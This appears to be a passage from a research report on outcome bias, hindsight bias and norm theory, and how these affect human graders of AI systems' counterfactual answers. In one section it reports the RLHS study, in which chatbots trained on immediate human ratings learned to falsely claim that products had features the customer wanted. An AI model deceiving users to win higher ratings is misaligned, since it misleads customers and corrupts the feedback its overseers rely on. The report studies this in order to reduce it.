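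A bad result may lower ratings partly by bringing certain arguments to mind. When Aiyer and colleagues asked people to explain their ratings, some objected that the choice belonged to the patient, not the physician. That objection is equally good whether or not the patient survives. Yet in two groups of almost the same size that read about a physician's decision, 29 people raised ethical concerns after a failure and only 16 after a success. Baron and Hershey had tested this explanation by asking 41 students how much each argument for and against the decision mattered. When a physician had chosen surgery, students gave more weight to the arguments in favour after a success. When the patient had chosen it, or when the decision was about a diagnostic test, the ratings shifted reliably but the weights did not, so this explanation accounts for only part of the effect.

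### Whether people think outcomes should count

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students in the first experiment whether they should take outcomes into account. Seven said no and one was unsure, but those seven had rated successful decisions higher. Four students believed that outcomes had not influenced them, yet all four had rated successful decisions higher, by 0.29 to 1.43 points.

A later experiment asked every student whether the outcome should affect their rating of the decision, and 29 of the 33 said it should not. The instructions stated that the physician knew nothing more than the students did and would not be the one operating, which ruled out surgical skill as a reason to care about the result. Those 29 students still rated decisions that turned out well 2.9 points higher on a scale from −30 to 30. After adjusting for the different scales, that gap is less than half as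 large as the one in the first experiment. Students who thought that outcomes should count gave various reasons, and one wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions."

Aiyer and colleagues asked nearly the same question and got a very different answer. Only 44 of their participants said that outcomes should not count, and the average answer was above 4 on a scale where 5 meant that people should definitely take the outcome into account. (The paper's discussion once describes the 44 as the people who thought outcomes important, but the scale and the averages show the opposite.) The 44 still rated a successful decision higher than a failed one (1.71 versus 0.96), with a $d$ of 0.64 and a wide interval from 0.21 to 1.08.

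The design may explain the reversal. Baron and Hershey's students had just rated the same decision twice with different endings, so they could see the point of the question. Someone who has read about only one operation may take "the outcome" to mean the consequences that a sensible physician weighs beforehand, such as pain relief and the risk of death. Either way, a developer can't assume that graders regard outcome bias as a mistake. Many may deliberately lower a mark after a death because they believe a careful judge would.

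### Ratings that depend on the path not taken

Baron and Hershey's third experiment comes closest to counterfactual questions, because the students learned what would have happened under the other choice. A man could take \$200 or an 80% chance of winning \$300. A fair roulette wheel would decide the gamble, and he would learn the result even if he took the \$200. Students rated his decision from −30 to 30.

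When he gambled, they gave him 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the \$200, they gave him 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 if it would have paid \$300. Across all the gambles in the experiment, the result of the chosen option moved ratings by 9.9 points on average, and the result of the rejected option moved them by about half as much, 5.0 points, although neither result could have guided a choice made before the wheel was spun.

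Baron and Hershey remark that they could not have run this test with medical cases, because the result of the rejected treatment is usually unknown. But an AI system that answers a counterfactual question supplies an estimate of that result. Suppose it replies that the man would probably have been alive a year later without surgery, but that operating was still the better bet. A grader who believes the estimate could then mark down the reply's judgment of the decision, even though that judgment is sound.

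### "Operating was the better bet" and "he should have waited"

The case gives enough numbers to check how far the man's death should move a grader. Without surgery, a 55-year-old with his condition could expect to live to 65, which is 10 more years. If the life expectancy of 70 applies to patients who survive the operation, then choosing surgery offered him an average of

$$0.92 \times 15 = 13.8 \text{ years},$$

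and less pain as well. A person who dreads an early death might still have refused, but "operating was the better bet" was a well-supported claim on the evidence available to the physician. The death doesn't alter that evidence.

Someone could also ask whether surgery was the better bet for this man as he really was, including any undetected frailty, and his death is relevant to that question. With the invented figures from the calculation of the justified update, it raises the estimate of the risk he faced from 8% to about 23%. At that risk, surgery offered about 11.5 expected years of life instead of 13.8, assuming for simplicity that frailty does not change the other two life expectancies. Surgery was still the better bet, but by a smaller margin. A grader who reads the claim this way should become less confident in it, but should not conclude that it is plainly wrong.

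After the man dies on the operating table, "he should have waited" seems more convincing because it sounds like "he would have lived longer if he had waited." That second claim is now almost certain, since nearly any alternative would have given him more time. But whether waiting would have turned out better is a separate question from whether it was the better choice. Someone who bets at even money that a die won't land on six, and then sees a six, would have done better not to bet, but it was still an excellent bet. A grader who concludes that the man should have waited because he would have lived longer is using the outcome to answer a question about the odds.

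Aiyer and colleagues describe an experiment on peer review that is closer to a grader's job than the heart case is, because the reviewers were also assessing reasoning on paper. Researchers sent reviewers one of two forged manuscripts that were identical except for their results, and reviewers were more inclined to recommend the one with positive results. Unlike graders of the heart case, the reviewers had one legitimate reason to favor positive results, since a journal may reasonably find them more interesting to publish.

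### Blame, and how much of it runs through probability

Users also ask AI systems who was to blame, and such questions usually involve a counterfactual. Philosophers have long argued about cases in which two people behave identically but only one causes harm, a problem they call moral luck. Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams wrote the best-known discussions of it. Many people feel that a drunk driver who kills a child is worse than one who gets home safely, and many also believe that people are responsible only for what they can control. These ideas conflict because neither driver controlled whether a child would step into the road.

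Kneer and Machery, in *No luck for moral luck*, asked people about a mother who leaves her two-year-old son standing beside a full bath for five minutes while she answers the phone. In one version he drowns, and in the other she finds him where she left him. People who read that he drowned put the probability of an accident at 59% on average, compared with 47% for people who read that he was safe. The 11-point difference is almost the same as the average shift in Fischhoff's experiments. The two groups gave similar answers about what the mother had known or believed, but differed on whether she *should* have believed that an accident was likely, which is roughly what lawyers mean by negligence.

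Kneer and Skoczeń examined the same chain of judgments in more detail in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*. In their story, Ms. Russel, a strawberry farmer, houses her workers beside a river that flooded two years earlier. She expects no flood this year and spends the flood-protection money on new kitchens. In one ending, the river stays low. In the other, an unexpected storm floods the lodgings and kills a worker and his two children. The 169 participants each read one ending and then rated how likely a flood had been, whether she had good reason to expect none, whether she should have been aware of the risk, and how much blame and punishment she deserved.

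The flood raised blame by a $d$ of 0.70 and punishment by 1.18. Kneer and Skoczeń then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of each effect passed through intermediate judgments. Almost all the effect on blame passed through the judgments that she had less reason to expect a dry year and that she ought to have seen the risk, and the remainder was not statistically significant. The intermediate judgments accounted for only about a third of the effect on punishment, and the other two-thirds appeared to come directly from the outcome.

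*They should have known better*, a pair of studies about careless drivers, also found that the outcome had a fairly slight effect on blame, mostly explained by perceived negligence, but a substantial direct effect on punishment. Nobes (2023) likewise found that people usually assign heavy punishment only when the person was negligent and the result was bad.

These analyses are weaker evidence about mechanism than they may look. With 169 participants, a remaining effect could exist without being statistically significant. Kneer and Skoczeń also always asked about probability before blame. People who already wanted to blame Ms. Russel could have raised their probability estimates to justify it, and the statistics would look much the same as if the estimates had led to the blame.

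Still, the results fit with Baron and Hershey's, because the stories differ in whether they state the odds. The flood story didn't tell readers how likely a flood was, so the outcome could change their estimate, and their blame changed with it. Baron and Hershey's students knew that 8% of patients die, but the outcome still affected their ratings. If graders mark down a reply about a flood for defending the farmer, the cause is probably mostly hindsight bias. If the case file gives the probability and graders accept it, the remaining drop is more likely to be outcome bias.

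### Seeing both outcomes side by side

Kneer and Machery also showed 95 people both versions of the bath story and had them rate both mothers. Kneer and Skoczeń had 84 people rate two farmers in the same way. The effects of outcome shrank in both studies.

| Judgment | Bath story, one ending each | Bath story, both endings | Flood story, one ending each | Flood story, both endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
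| Blame ($d$) | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Punishment ($d$) | 0.79 | 0.47 | 1.18 | 0.63 |

The averages don't show how many people dropped the distinction altogether. In the bath story, 87% blamed the two mothers equally and 64% gave them the same punishment. In the flood story, more than 60% blamed the two farmers equally, but only 49% chose the same punishment. So the effect on blame that remains after the comparison comes from a minority, and many people seem to believe, even after thinking about it, that worse results deserve heavier punishment.

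Kneer and Skoczeń use this to test whether an effect is a bias. If an outcome affects people's judgment when they see one case but not when they can compare two, they are breaking their own standard in the single case. By this test, the effects on probability, negligence and (more tentatively) blame are errors, but at least part of the effect on punishment isn't.

The test is not decisive, because a perfectly rational judge could rate the cases differently when they come separately and alike when they come together. A reader who sees two stories that are identical except for their endings can infer that only luck separated them. A reader who sees one story has no such hint, and may reasonably suspect that the flooded farmer missed some warning. Nobes raises the same doubt about whether hindsight bias or rational updating explains these results. The objection is weaker for the heart case,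 because Baron and Hershey told students that they had all the relevant information.

Outcome bias shrank in these experiments when people saw the same conduct with different endings. Graders often compare two replies to one question, but this doesn't give developers the same benefit, because both replies concern the same outcome. A grader choosing between "operating was the better bet" and "he should have waited" for the heart patient sees only the case in which he died.

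### When a bad outcome is evidence of a bad decision

Baron and Hershey, like Hedden, accept that a result can be a clue to what the decision-maker knew, and they never claimed that people should always ignore outcomes. After a space-shuttle accident, for example, it is sensible to suspect a bad decision until an inquiry shows otherwise.

A small calculation shows how strong the clue can be. Suppose a grader knows nothing about how the physician reached his decision, and believes that 10% of such decisions are careless. Careless decisions end in death 30% of the time and sound ones 8% of the time. After a death, the chance that the decision was careless becomes

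$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.30}{0.10 \times 0.30 + 0.90 \times 0.08} \approx 0.29.$$

After a success it falls to about 8%. The grader is right to think less of the physician whose patient died, although the decision was probably still sound. If the grader can read the physician's full reasoning and see that it was careful, the death adds nothing to this judgment.

According to the summary by Lipshitz (1995) in *Judgment by Outcomes*, Hershey and Baron (1992) argued in *Judgment by outcomes* that other researchers' studies of people judging by outcomes had failed to establish that doing so was a bias. Lipshitz replied that this criticism rests on a probabilistic version of a logical fallacy, affirming the consequent, and that psychologists can study how people judge by outcomes without deciding whether they are wrong to do so. The fallacy here is to reason that bad decisions lead to bad outcomes,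 this outcome was bad, so the decision was bad. That argument is deductively invalid, but its probabilistic version can be good reasoning, as the calculation above shows, provided that bad decisions end badly more often than good ones and the judge doesn't already know how good the decision was.

An outcome can also be evidence about the odds. Baron and Hershey's last experiment used a deck of 26 red and 26 black cards and a "mystery deck" with an unknown mixture, and a red card won \$20. Drawing a red card from the ordinary deck and putting it back doesn't change the chance of drawing another, but drawing one from the mystery deck suggests that it holds many red cards. If every mixture was equally likely at the start, the chance of drawing another red card from the mystery deck rises from a half to about two-thirds.

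In this experiment, 111 students in a course on decision-making read about a fellow student who had chosen each deck once. For 58 of them, the fellow student had picked the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. Half of these 58 heard that the student had won both draws, and half that the student had lost both. Switching after a win was the poorer choice, since the mystery deck now looked better, and switching after a loss was wise. Yet after hearing the outcome, people's willingness to let this student choose for them tended to change in the wrong direction. Of the 29 who heard about the wins, 13 became more willing and one less. Of the 29 who heard about the losses, 3 became more willing and 12 less.

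An AI system's reply usually sets out its argument in full, so the outcome adds little to what a grader can learn about the quality of the reasoning. The outcome can, however, be evidence about the reply's factual claims. Suppose the reply gives the risk of death as 8%, and a grader with no other source thinks 16% equally likely. After one death, the grader should consider 16% twice as likely as 8%. If the 8% comes from records of thousands of operations, one death should hardly change the grader's view. Many outcomes together are a strong test. If the system had estimated 8% for each of 100 similar patients and 20 of them died, its estimate would almost certainly be too low.

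### Feedback after simulated outcomes

The best argument for letting graders see outcomes comes from an experiment on training AI systems. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a reply as soon as they have read it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* that this rating depends on how the reader expects things to turn out, and that the reply itself can make those expectations too optimistic. Training then rewards the system for raising expectations. Their alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, predicts what would probably happen after the user acts on the advice and shows this to the judge before the rating.

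They tested it on chatbots that advise people on shopping, restaurants and university courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot has a table of three products, with their prices and eight features each, that the customer can't see. The customer asks for advice and then buys one of the three or nothing. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, rated the chatbot as the customer and also simulated whether the purchase met the customer's needs. For each task, the team collected 10,000 comparisons for training and another 1,000 for validation.

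Liang and colleagues scored the customer's actual outcome as −1 for buying a product that lacked a required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and, for buying a suitable product, the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid. With immediate ratings, the customer's satisfaction rose throughout training while this score fell, ending below zero. With ratings given after the simulated outcome, both rose. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, which no product had. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them did, while the one trained with hindsight truthfully said that none did. They also report an online study in which real people did better, and were more satisfied, with the chatbots trained with hindsight. Those chatbots also scored higher on general tests of truthfulness, though they were trained only on shopping.

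None of this contradicts Baron and Hershey, because they would want a judge to use outcomes in cases like the shopping task. The chatbot has information that the customer lacks, and luck has almost no effect on how the advice turns out. A television either has 8K resolution or it doesn't, so a disappointed customer has usually discovered a false statement. The heart patient's death doesn't show that the advice to operate contained one.

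Luck could still affect the grade when the chatbot is honestly unsure. Liang and colleagues included products whose listings don't specify a feature. Suppose the chatbot says that the listing doesn't give the resolution, and the customer buys the TV anyway, which turns out to be 4K when they wanted a higher resolution. A judge with outcome bias might mark down that honest reply, but might reward the same reply if the customer had been luckier.

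The method's main limit for counterfactual questions is that a simulated outcome normally shows only what came of the user's actual choice. A customer who learns only that the new television works has no reason to complain that the chatbot failed to mention a cheaper one. In a shop, researchers can fix this because the product table records what every other choice would have brought. Liang and colleagues tried a fuller version, oracle hindsight, which gives the judge the "full set of hindsight information". Satisfaction matched real benefit most closely in this version.

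No such table exists for a man who died in surgery. A developer could ask a model to simulate his year without the operation, but the simulation would itself be an answer to the counterfactual question the grader is supposed to judge. Liang and colleagues point out that errors in a simulator do little harm to honesty, because the chatbot gains nothing by distorting a simulation that doesn't depend on its reply. This protects the training from manipulation but doesn't make the simulated year accurate, and a grader who trusted it would reward whichever reply agreed with the simulator.

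## Which alternative past a grader imagines: norm theory and exceptional events

A grader has to imagine the heart patient's year without the operation, because nobody can observe it. The grader must decide what to change about the past, then work out what would have followed. Some features of the past are more mutable, or easier to imagine differently, than others. When something unusual comes before a bad outcome, people tend to imagine the usual thing happening instead. An AI system's reply that does the same may feel right to a grader even if another reply is more accurate.

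### The missed flight and the fatal drive

In *The Simulation Heuristic*, Kahneman and Tversky (1981) proposed that people answer many questions about events by running something like a mental simulation. They set up a starting situation, let it play out, and judge how likely an ending is by how easily the simulation reaches it.

In one of Kahneman and Tversky's stories, Mr. Crane and Mr. Tees share a limousine to the airport, get stuck in traffic, and arrive 30 minutes after both their flights were due to leave. Mr. Crane's flight left on time, but Mr. Tees's was delayed and left only five minutes before they arrived. Asked who would be more upset, 96% of students chose Mr. Tees. Both men had expected to miss their flights and did, but it is easier to imagine Mr. Tees arriving five minutes earlier than Mr. Crane arriving 30 minutes earlier.

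In another story, a banker named Mr. Jones dies while driving home from work. He brakes for an amber light that he could easily have driven through. When the light changes, he sets off, and a teenage boy on drugs rams his car with a truck. In one version, Mr. Jones leaves the office at his regular time but takes the shore road to enjoy the view. In the other, he takes his regular route but leaves early to do some chores. Students read one version and completed the sentence "If only..." as his family and friends might have done.

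| What the student changed first | Unusual route (65 answers) | Unusual departure time (62 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| The route | 33 (51%) | 8 (13%) |
| The time he left | 2 (3%) | 16 (26%) |
| Braking at the amber light | 14 (22%) | 19 (31%) |
| The boy's presence | 13 (20%) | 18 (29%) |
| Something else | 3 (5%) | 1 (2%) |

(The totals are slightly higher than the group sizes of 62 and 61 that Kahneman and Tversky state.)

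Students changed the route four times as often when it was unusual, and the departure time eight times as often. Of the 59 who changed the route or the departure time, 49 replaced something unusual with something usual. But about half the students who read about the shore road changed something else, and in the early-departure version more students changed the braking or the boy than the departure time.

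Kahneman and Tversky compare imagining changes to an event to cross-country skiing, where going downhill is easier than climbing. Restoring what is normal is a downhill change, and introducing something unlikely is an uphill one. A horizontal change swaps one arbitrary value for another that is just as likely. No student made a horizontal change, such as writing that Mr. Jones would have lived if he had reached the junction two or three seconds earlier, although he would have. The meeting of the two vehicles at that moment was the most improbable part of the story, so people don't undo an accident by removing its least likely condition.

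The past people imagine also depends on whom they are attending to. In another version, students learned that the boy, Tom, had quarrelled with his father and grabbed the truck keys from a table. Of those who completed the sentence for Tom's relatives, 68% removed him from the scene, usually by imagining that the keys had not been there. Only 28% of those who answered for Mr. Jones's relatives mentioned Tom at all. A grader may likewise imagine different pasts depending on whether someone asks an AI system what the physician could have done differently or what the patient could have.

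### Alternatives that come to mind after the event

Kahneman and Miller (1986), in *Norm Theory*, built a general theory on these observations. They argue that people often have no expectation about an event until it happens. People then judge how normal it is by comparing it with the similar occasions it reminds them of and the alternatives they construct. Suppose a guest in a restaurant winces on tasting the soup. The people at the next table don't predict that a second guest will stifle a cry after tasting it, but if that happens it seems normal to them, because it reminds them of the wince.

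This explains why people usually imagine an exceptional event replaced by a normal one rather than the reverse. An accident on the shore road reminds them of all the days when Mr. Jones drove home the usual way, while an accident on the usual road mostly reminds them of other drives along it.

Kahneman and Miller define how normal something is by how readily it comes to mind, which they call its availability. If $A(v)$ is the availability of a value $v$, such as a particular route, its normality is

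$$N(v) = \frac{A(v)}{\max_w A(w)},$$

so the most available value always has a normality of 1. Suppose that availability simply follows how often Mr. Jones takes each route. If he takes the regular route on 19 days out of 20 and the shore road on the other, the regular route has a normality of 1 and the shore road about 0.05. If he instead rotates evenly among four routes, each has a probability of 25% but a normality of 1, and an accident on any of them would not seem to involve anything unusual. Normality also differs from probability when people combine events. It can be less surprising to hear that the favourite lost the first set of a tennis match and won the match than to hear only that the favourite lost the first set, although the combination is less probable.

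Kahneman and Miller argue that an outcome seems inevitable when no alternative comes readily to mind. If the heart patient's treatment was routine throughout, graders may therefore find it easier to believe that he would have died anyway. But Roese and Olson found that "if only" thoughts can also strengthen hindsight bias.

Unusualness is only one thing that makes a feature easy to imagine differently. People also prefer to imagine improvements. In a card game that Kahneman and Miller describe, most people who had to change one card to reverse the result strengthened the losing hand instead of weakening the winning one. A reader of Fischhoff's passage may likewise find it easier to imagine the Gurkhas with more men than the British with worse commanders. Kahneman and Miller also had some preliminary support for the idea that people more readily undo events they can picture, such as a car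 accident, than events they can't, such as a heart attack. If that is right, a grader will undo the heart patient's operation more easily than the hidden weakness of his heart.

Reports of an assault often treat the attacker's behaviour as given, which makes it easiest to imagine the victim acting differently. Kahneman and Miller suggest that this is one reason people blame victims. "She would have been safe if she had gone home another way" may be accurate, but a grader who rewards it as an explanation of the assault is judging responsibility by whose behaviour is easier to imagine changing, which can be unfair to the victim.

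### Regret, blame and compensation

The exceptionality effect is the tendency to feel or expect stronger regret, blame or "if only" thoughts when a bad outcome follows unusual behaviour. Kahneman and Miller showed it with two comparisons. In one, Mr. Jones almost never picks up hitch-hikers and Mr. Smith often does. Each gives a man a ride and is robbed. Of 138 people, 88% expected Mr. Jones to feel more regret. In the other, 82% of 92 people thought that a driver who had an accident on an unusual route would be more upset than one who had a similar accident on his regular route.

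Kutscher and Feldman (2018), in *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret*, repeated both with 342 Americans recruited online and got almost the same results, 92% and 81%. FORRT's replication atlas records this as a success in *Norm theory*, its entry for the 1986 paper.

A related experiment did not replicate as well. Dale Miller and Cathy McFarland had asked people how much compensation a man should receive after a robber shot him in a shop. People awarded over $100,000 more when he had gone there only because his regular shop had closed for renovations. Kutscher and Feldman tested this in their first sample and again in a second sample of 342 people. They found a $d$ of 0.09 and then 0.05, compared with 0.36 in the original, and both confidence intervals ended below 0.36. They had to reconstruct the story because the original paper did not print it, so their version may have lacked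 some detail. But the same people did expect the victim to feel more regret when his regular shop had been closed, with a $d$ of 0.50 and 0.56.

A grade is probably more like a compensation award than a feeling of regret. Kutscher and Feldman suggest that people who decide on compensation may try to assess the harm objectively, as a judge would. A conscientious grader may do the same and show less of the effect than the regret figures imply.

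The hitch-hiker story also shows that regret and blame can differ. Most people expected Mr. Jones, who made an exception, to regret the ride more, but 77% in the original study and 91% in the replication expected others to be more critical of Mr. Smith, who took the risk every week. Graders also judge from the outside, so they may find Mr. Jones's regret natural and still prefer a reply that faults Mr. Smith.

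Fillon, Kutscher and Feldman (2020) combined 48 studies in *Impact of past behavior normality*. In 35 of them, people judged unusual and routine behaviour separately, and the average effect was a $g$ of 0.60 ($g$ is $d$ corrected for small samples). In the other 13, people saw both kinds of behaviour together and compared them, as in the hitch-hiker story, and the average was 1.98. Fillon and colleagues consider the larger figure inflated, because people seldom see two such cases side by side in ordinary life. The smaller figure is the better guide for graders, who normally see one course of events.

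| What the 35 experiments measured | Average effect ($g$) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Regret and other negative feelings | 0.66 | 0.40 to 0.92 |
| Punishment of the offender | 0.51 | 0.30 to 0.73 |
| Self-blame | 0.44 | 0.18 to 0.69 |
| Counterfactual thoughts | 0.39 | 0.08 to 0.70 |
| Compensation for the victim | 0.39 | 0.11 to 0.66 |

Of these, counterfactual thoughts are the closest to what a grader does, but their average effect comes from only five experiments. That average also fits norm theory poorly. If unusual events caused regret only by making alternatives easier to imagine, the effect on thoughts should be at least as large as the effect on regret. It looks smaller, but the intervals overlap too much to be sure.

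Selective publication does not seem to explain the results. One statistical method suggested that eight studies with weaker effects were missing, but most of the corrected estimates stayed between 0.55 and 0.60, and the five unpublished experiments averaged 0.61.

### Actions, and things nobody controls

Kahneman and Tversky also found that people regret what they did more than what they failed to do. Mr. Paul owns shares in company A and considers switching to company B, but decides against it. Mr. George owns shares in company B and switches to company A. Each then learns that he would be $1,200 better off with shares in company B. According to Kahneman and Miller, 92% of people expected Mr. George to feel more regret, although the counterfactual claim "he would have been $1,200 richer with B" is equally true of both men.

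Kahneman and Miller's explanation is that not acting is usually normal, so people find it easier to imagine away an action than to imagine one that never happened. Feldman (2019), in *What is normal?*, tested this by changing the norm. In one experiment, 231 students in Hong Kong imagined a society that valued either action or inaction. Two football coaches had either both lost their previous match 4–0 or both won it 4–0. One then replaced three players, the other kept his team the same, and both lost the next match. Students rated who would feel more regret from 1 (definitely the coach who changed nothing) to 6 (definitely the coach who made changes). When the society valued action and the previous match had been a defeat, the average rating was 2.81, below the midpoint of 3.5, so students expected more regret from the coach who had changed nothing.

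This bears on how graders treat the heart patient and his mirror image, a man who declined the operation and died within the year. Would the second man have survived surgery? With the invented figures from the calculation of the justified update, 8% of all patients are frail and die within a year without surgery, and 4% are not frail and die. His chance of having been frail is therefore two-thirds, and his chance of surviving the operation would have been

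$$1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.30 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.025\right) \approx 0.79.$$

If the man who died without surgery had had the operation, his chance of being alive at the end of the year would have been somewhat lower than his chance of surviving the operation, since some men die after a successful one. The man who died in surgery would have had a 69% chance of being alive a year later without it. So "he would have lived if he had had the operation" and "he would have lived if he had not had it" deserve roughly similar confidence. A grader who finds it easier to imagine removing an operation than adding one may trust the claim about the man who had surgery more. If the grader thinks of bypass surgery as standard treatment for such patients, the preference could run the other way, as it did with the coaches.

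Control may also matter. Fillon and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people were more likely to mentally undo events that someone could have controlled. They wanted to test whether unusual behaviour has a stronger effect when the person chose it freely, but they found only one usable result for behaviour outside the person's control. In Kutscher and Feldman's robbery story, people expected somewhat more regret from a man who had gone to the other shop for a change than from one whose regular shop had closed. The difference was significant in the second sample ($d$ = 0.42) but not in the first ($d$ = 0.24), so the evidence that control affects regret is suggestive at best.

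If graders do prefer controllable changes, they will sometimes prefer the less certain claim. Suppose the man who died in surgery was frail, and a sound heart would have cut his risk of dying in the operation from 30% to 2.5%. Then "with a sound heart he would have survived the operation" has at least an 11 in 12 chance of being right, while "without the operation he would have been alive a year later" has a 60% chance. But the physician could have decided differently, whereas nobody could have given the man a different heart, so graders may well think a reply about the decision is the better answer to "what would have saved him?"

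### The same risk on every road

Mr. Jones's accident allows a cleaner test, because the risks of ordinary driving are so small. Suppose that every route home carries a 1 in 100,000 risk of a fatal accident, and that the boy would have driven through the same junction whatever Mr. Jones did. Had Mr. Jones taken the other road, his chance of getting home alive would have been

$$1 - \frac{1}{100{,}000} = 99.999\%.$$

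Whether he died on the shore road or on his usual route, the claim that he would have lived if he had taken the other road is almost certainly true, and equally so in both cases. Yet 51% of the students changed the route when it was unusual, and only 13% did when it was his regular one. People may feel that a world in which he kept to his habits is more similar to ours, but that doesn't make the claim about it any truer.

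His death could be evidence of something that would also have put him at risk on the other road, as the heart patient's death was evidence of frailty, but here that hardly matters. Even if a grader concluded from the accident that he was a bad driver with ten times the normal risk, his chance of surviving the other road would still have been 99.99%. A difference between the roads would also matter little. If the shore road were five times as dangerous, the chance of surviving it would be 99.995% instead of 99.999%.

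Suppose a user asks an AI system what would have saved Mr. Jones, and a grader has to choose between two replies. One is that he would have lived if he had taken his usual route home. The other is that almost any change would have saved him, including leaving a few seconds earlier, that the shore road was no more dangerous than his usual route, and that the drugged driver was the danger worth removing. Both replies correctly state or imply that the usual route would have saved him, but the second is more informative. If drivers on drugs cause 40% of such deaths, keeping them off the road would lower Mr. Jones's risk on future drives from 1 in 100,000 to 0.6 in 100,000, while going back to his usual route would not lower it at all. A grader who sees the unusual detour as the obvious thing to regret may still choose the first reply, especially since it is shorter.

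That prediction is an inference, since few of the studies measured probability. Most measured regret, blame, compensation or the thoughts people listed. A student who wrote "if only he had taken his usual route" would probably have agreed, if asked, that leaving a minute later would also have saved Mr. Jones. The "if only" task shows which alternative comes to mind first, and people can think of one first without believing the others false.

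The few measurements of something close to probability suggest that people can keep it apart from regret. Kahneman and Miller report that people judged the chance of being shot to be very low, and indistinguishable, in both of Miller and McFarland's shops, even though they awarded different compensation. Kutscher and Feldman asked to what extent each driver's accident was "just a random coincidence", and the average was about 5.7 out of 7 for both the usual and the unusual route, but two-thirds of the same people called the driver on the unusual route less lucky. These questions were about the accident itself. To find out whether the effect reaches the judgments that graders make, researchers would have to ask how likely the driver was to get home safely on the other road, and vary only which road was his usual one.

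Until someone does that, we can reasonably expect more trouble when graders compare replies that change different things than when they judge a stated probability for a stated change. A grader comparing such replies can choose the one whose alternative comes to mind most easily, without misjudging any probability.

### When the normal alternative is the right one

People have good reason to pay attention to what is unusual. A building fire needs both a spark and oxygen, but people name the spark as the cause. Kahneman and Miller, following the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, hold that a cause must be something that could easily have been otherwise. Oxygen is there every day, so it doesn't explain why the building burned on this day. Thomas Icard, Jonathan Kominsky and Joshua Knobe, and separately Tadeg Quillien, have developed formal models in which people mostly consider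 normal alternatives and credit a factor with causing an outcome if the outcome varies with it across those alternatives. This habit picks out causes that are useful to know about, because someone who wants to prevent the next fire can do something about sparks.

This defence applies to choosing which cause to name, but it does not justify naming every unusual feature. Sparks are rare and make fires more likely. Mr. Jones rarely took the shore road, but if both roads were equally risky, taking it did not make an accident more likely. Over thousands of drives, his accident rate would be the same on both roads, so naming the road would not help prevent another accident. A grader who uses normality to choose among causes has to check that the unusual feature also affects the outcome in other cases.

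Which feature counts as unusual also depends on what the user wants to know. In an example that Kahneman and Miller take from Hart and Honoré, a man with a stomach ulcer eats parsnips and gets indigestion. His wife blames the parsnips, because she compares today with other days when he had the ulcer and felt well. His doctor blames the ulcer, because he compares this man with other people who eat parsnips. Both can be right. Miller found a similar split when he asked student and graduate nurses why they had gone into nursing. The students more often mentioned the profession and the graduates their own personalities, but the difference disappeared when he asked why they had chosen nursing rather than some other profession. When two graders disagree about an AI system's explanation, they may also be answering different questions.

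Normality is also useful when a question leaves the alternative open. "If Mr. Jones had not taken the shore road" doesn't specify what he would have done instead, and the sensible guess is that he would have taken his regular route, since that is the most probable. Even then, Kahneman and Tversky point out, people can imagine the alternative in different ways. To imagine a civil war in Saudi Arabia, they can add the war to the country as it is or first change the country so that a war becomes likely, and the two methods can lead to different predictions. For the heart patient, a grader could picture the same man declining surgery, or could reason that men who decline usually feel better than he did and picture a healthier man. Pearl's three-step procedure requires picturing the same man.

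The defence no longer applies once the antecedent and its replacement are fixed. If "without the operation" means that the man would have carried on with drugs, his chance of being alive a year later depends on his heart and on how well the drugs work, not on how often his hospital operates on such patients.

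## Why some counterfactual claims sound right to a grader

Even when a question specifies what changes about the past, a grader still has to judge what would have followed. Two replies about the heart patient may agree that he would have stayed on drugs instead of having surgery, but disagree about whether he would have survived the year. One reply will usually sound more believable. In experiments, that impression depends partly on how closely the imagined events resemble the real ones. People's theories and political loyalties also affect it.

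### Resemblance to what happened

Stanley, Stewart and De Brigard (2017), in *Counterfactual Plausibility and Comparative Similarity*, had 44 people describe 34 events from their own lives. In one example, a student arrives late for a chemistry lecture and trips over a backpack in front of everyone. A week later, participants imagined a better or worse version of each event, such as jumping over the backpack. The next day they imagined the same versions again and rated each from 1 to 7 for plausibility, similarity to the real event, and ease of imagining.

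The more similar an imagined version of an event seemed to the real one, the more plausible people found it, with a correlation of 0.41 for better versions and 0.42 for worse ones. Ease of imagining, which was central to Kahneman and Tversky's account, had correlations with plausibility of only 0.22 and 0.15. Even a model that combined the ratings accounted for only 24% of the variation in plausibility for better versions and 18% for worse ones.

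The average ratings don't fit the idea perfectly either. When people changed happy events, they rated the better versions as much more similar to reality than the worse ones (3.99 against 2.72), but about equally plausible (4.31 against 4.23). If similarity mattered as much between these groups as it did within them, the gap in plausibility would have been about half a point. Something else must have offset the effect of similarity, perhaps people's readiness to believe that good things could have gone wrong.

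People might also call an imagined version of events similar to reality because they already find it plausible. De Brigard, Henne and Stanley (2021), in *Perceived similarity of imagined possible worlds affects judgments of counterfactual plausibility*, tested which judgment affects the other as part of seven studies with 6,405 participants. When people attended to differences between the imagined world and the real one, they thought the two less similar and tended to find the counterfactual less plausible. Attending to what the worlds had in common had the opposite effect on both judgments.

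A reply's wording could therefore change its grade without changing its claim. Two replies might both predict that the man would have lived. One might stress that he would have had the same heart, doctors and home, while the other might describe the new drugs and changed habits of the year he would have lived through. A grader may trust the first reply more.

The pattern seems to extend from personal memories to public facts, which are mostly what graders judge. A conference abstract in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Schedule of Events* describes a study in which more than 400 younger and older adults judged counterfactual statements in eight areas of knowledge. Plausibility again correlated strongly with perceived similarity to reality, especially among the older adults.

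For the man who died in surgery, a grader probably favours "he would have died anyway", because a past in which he still dies looks more like the real one. Hindsight bias can push the grader towards the same answer, so it may be hard to tell whether the judgment comes from that bias or from the similarity.

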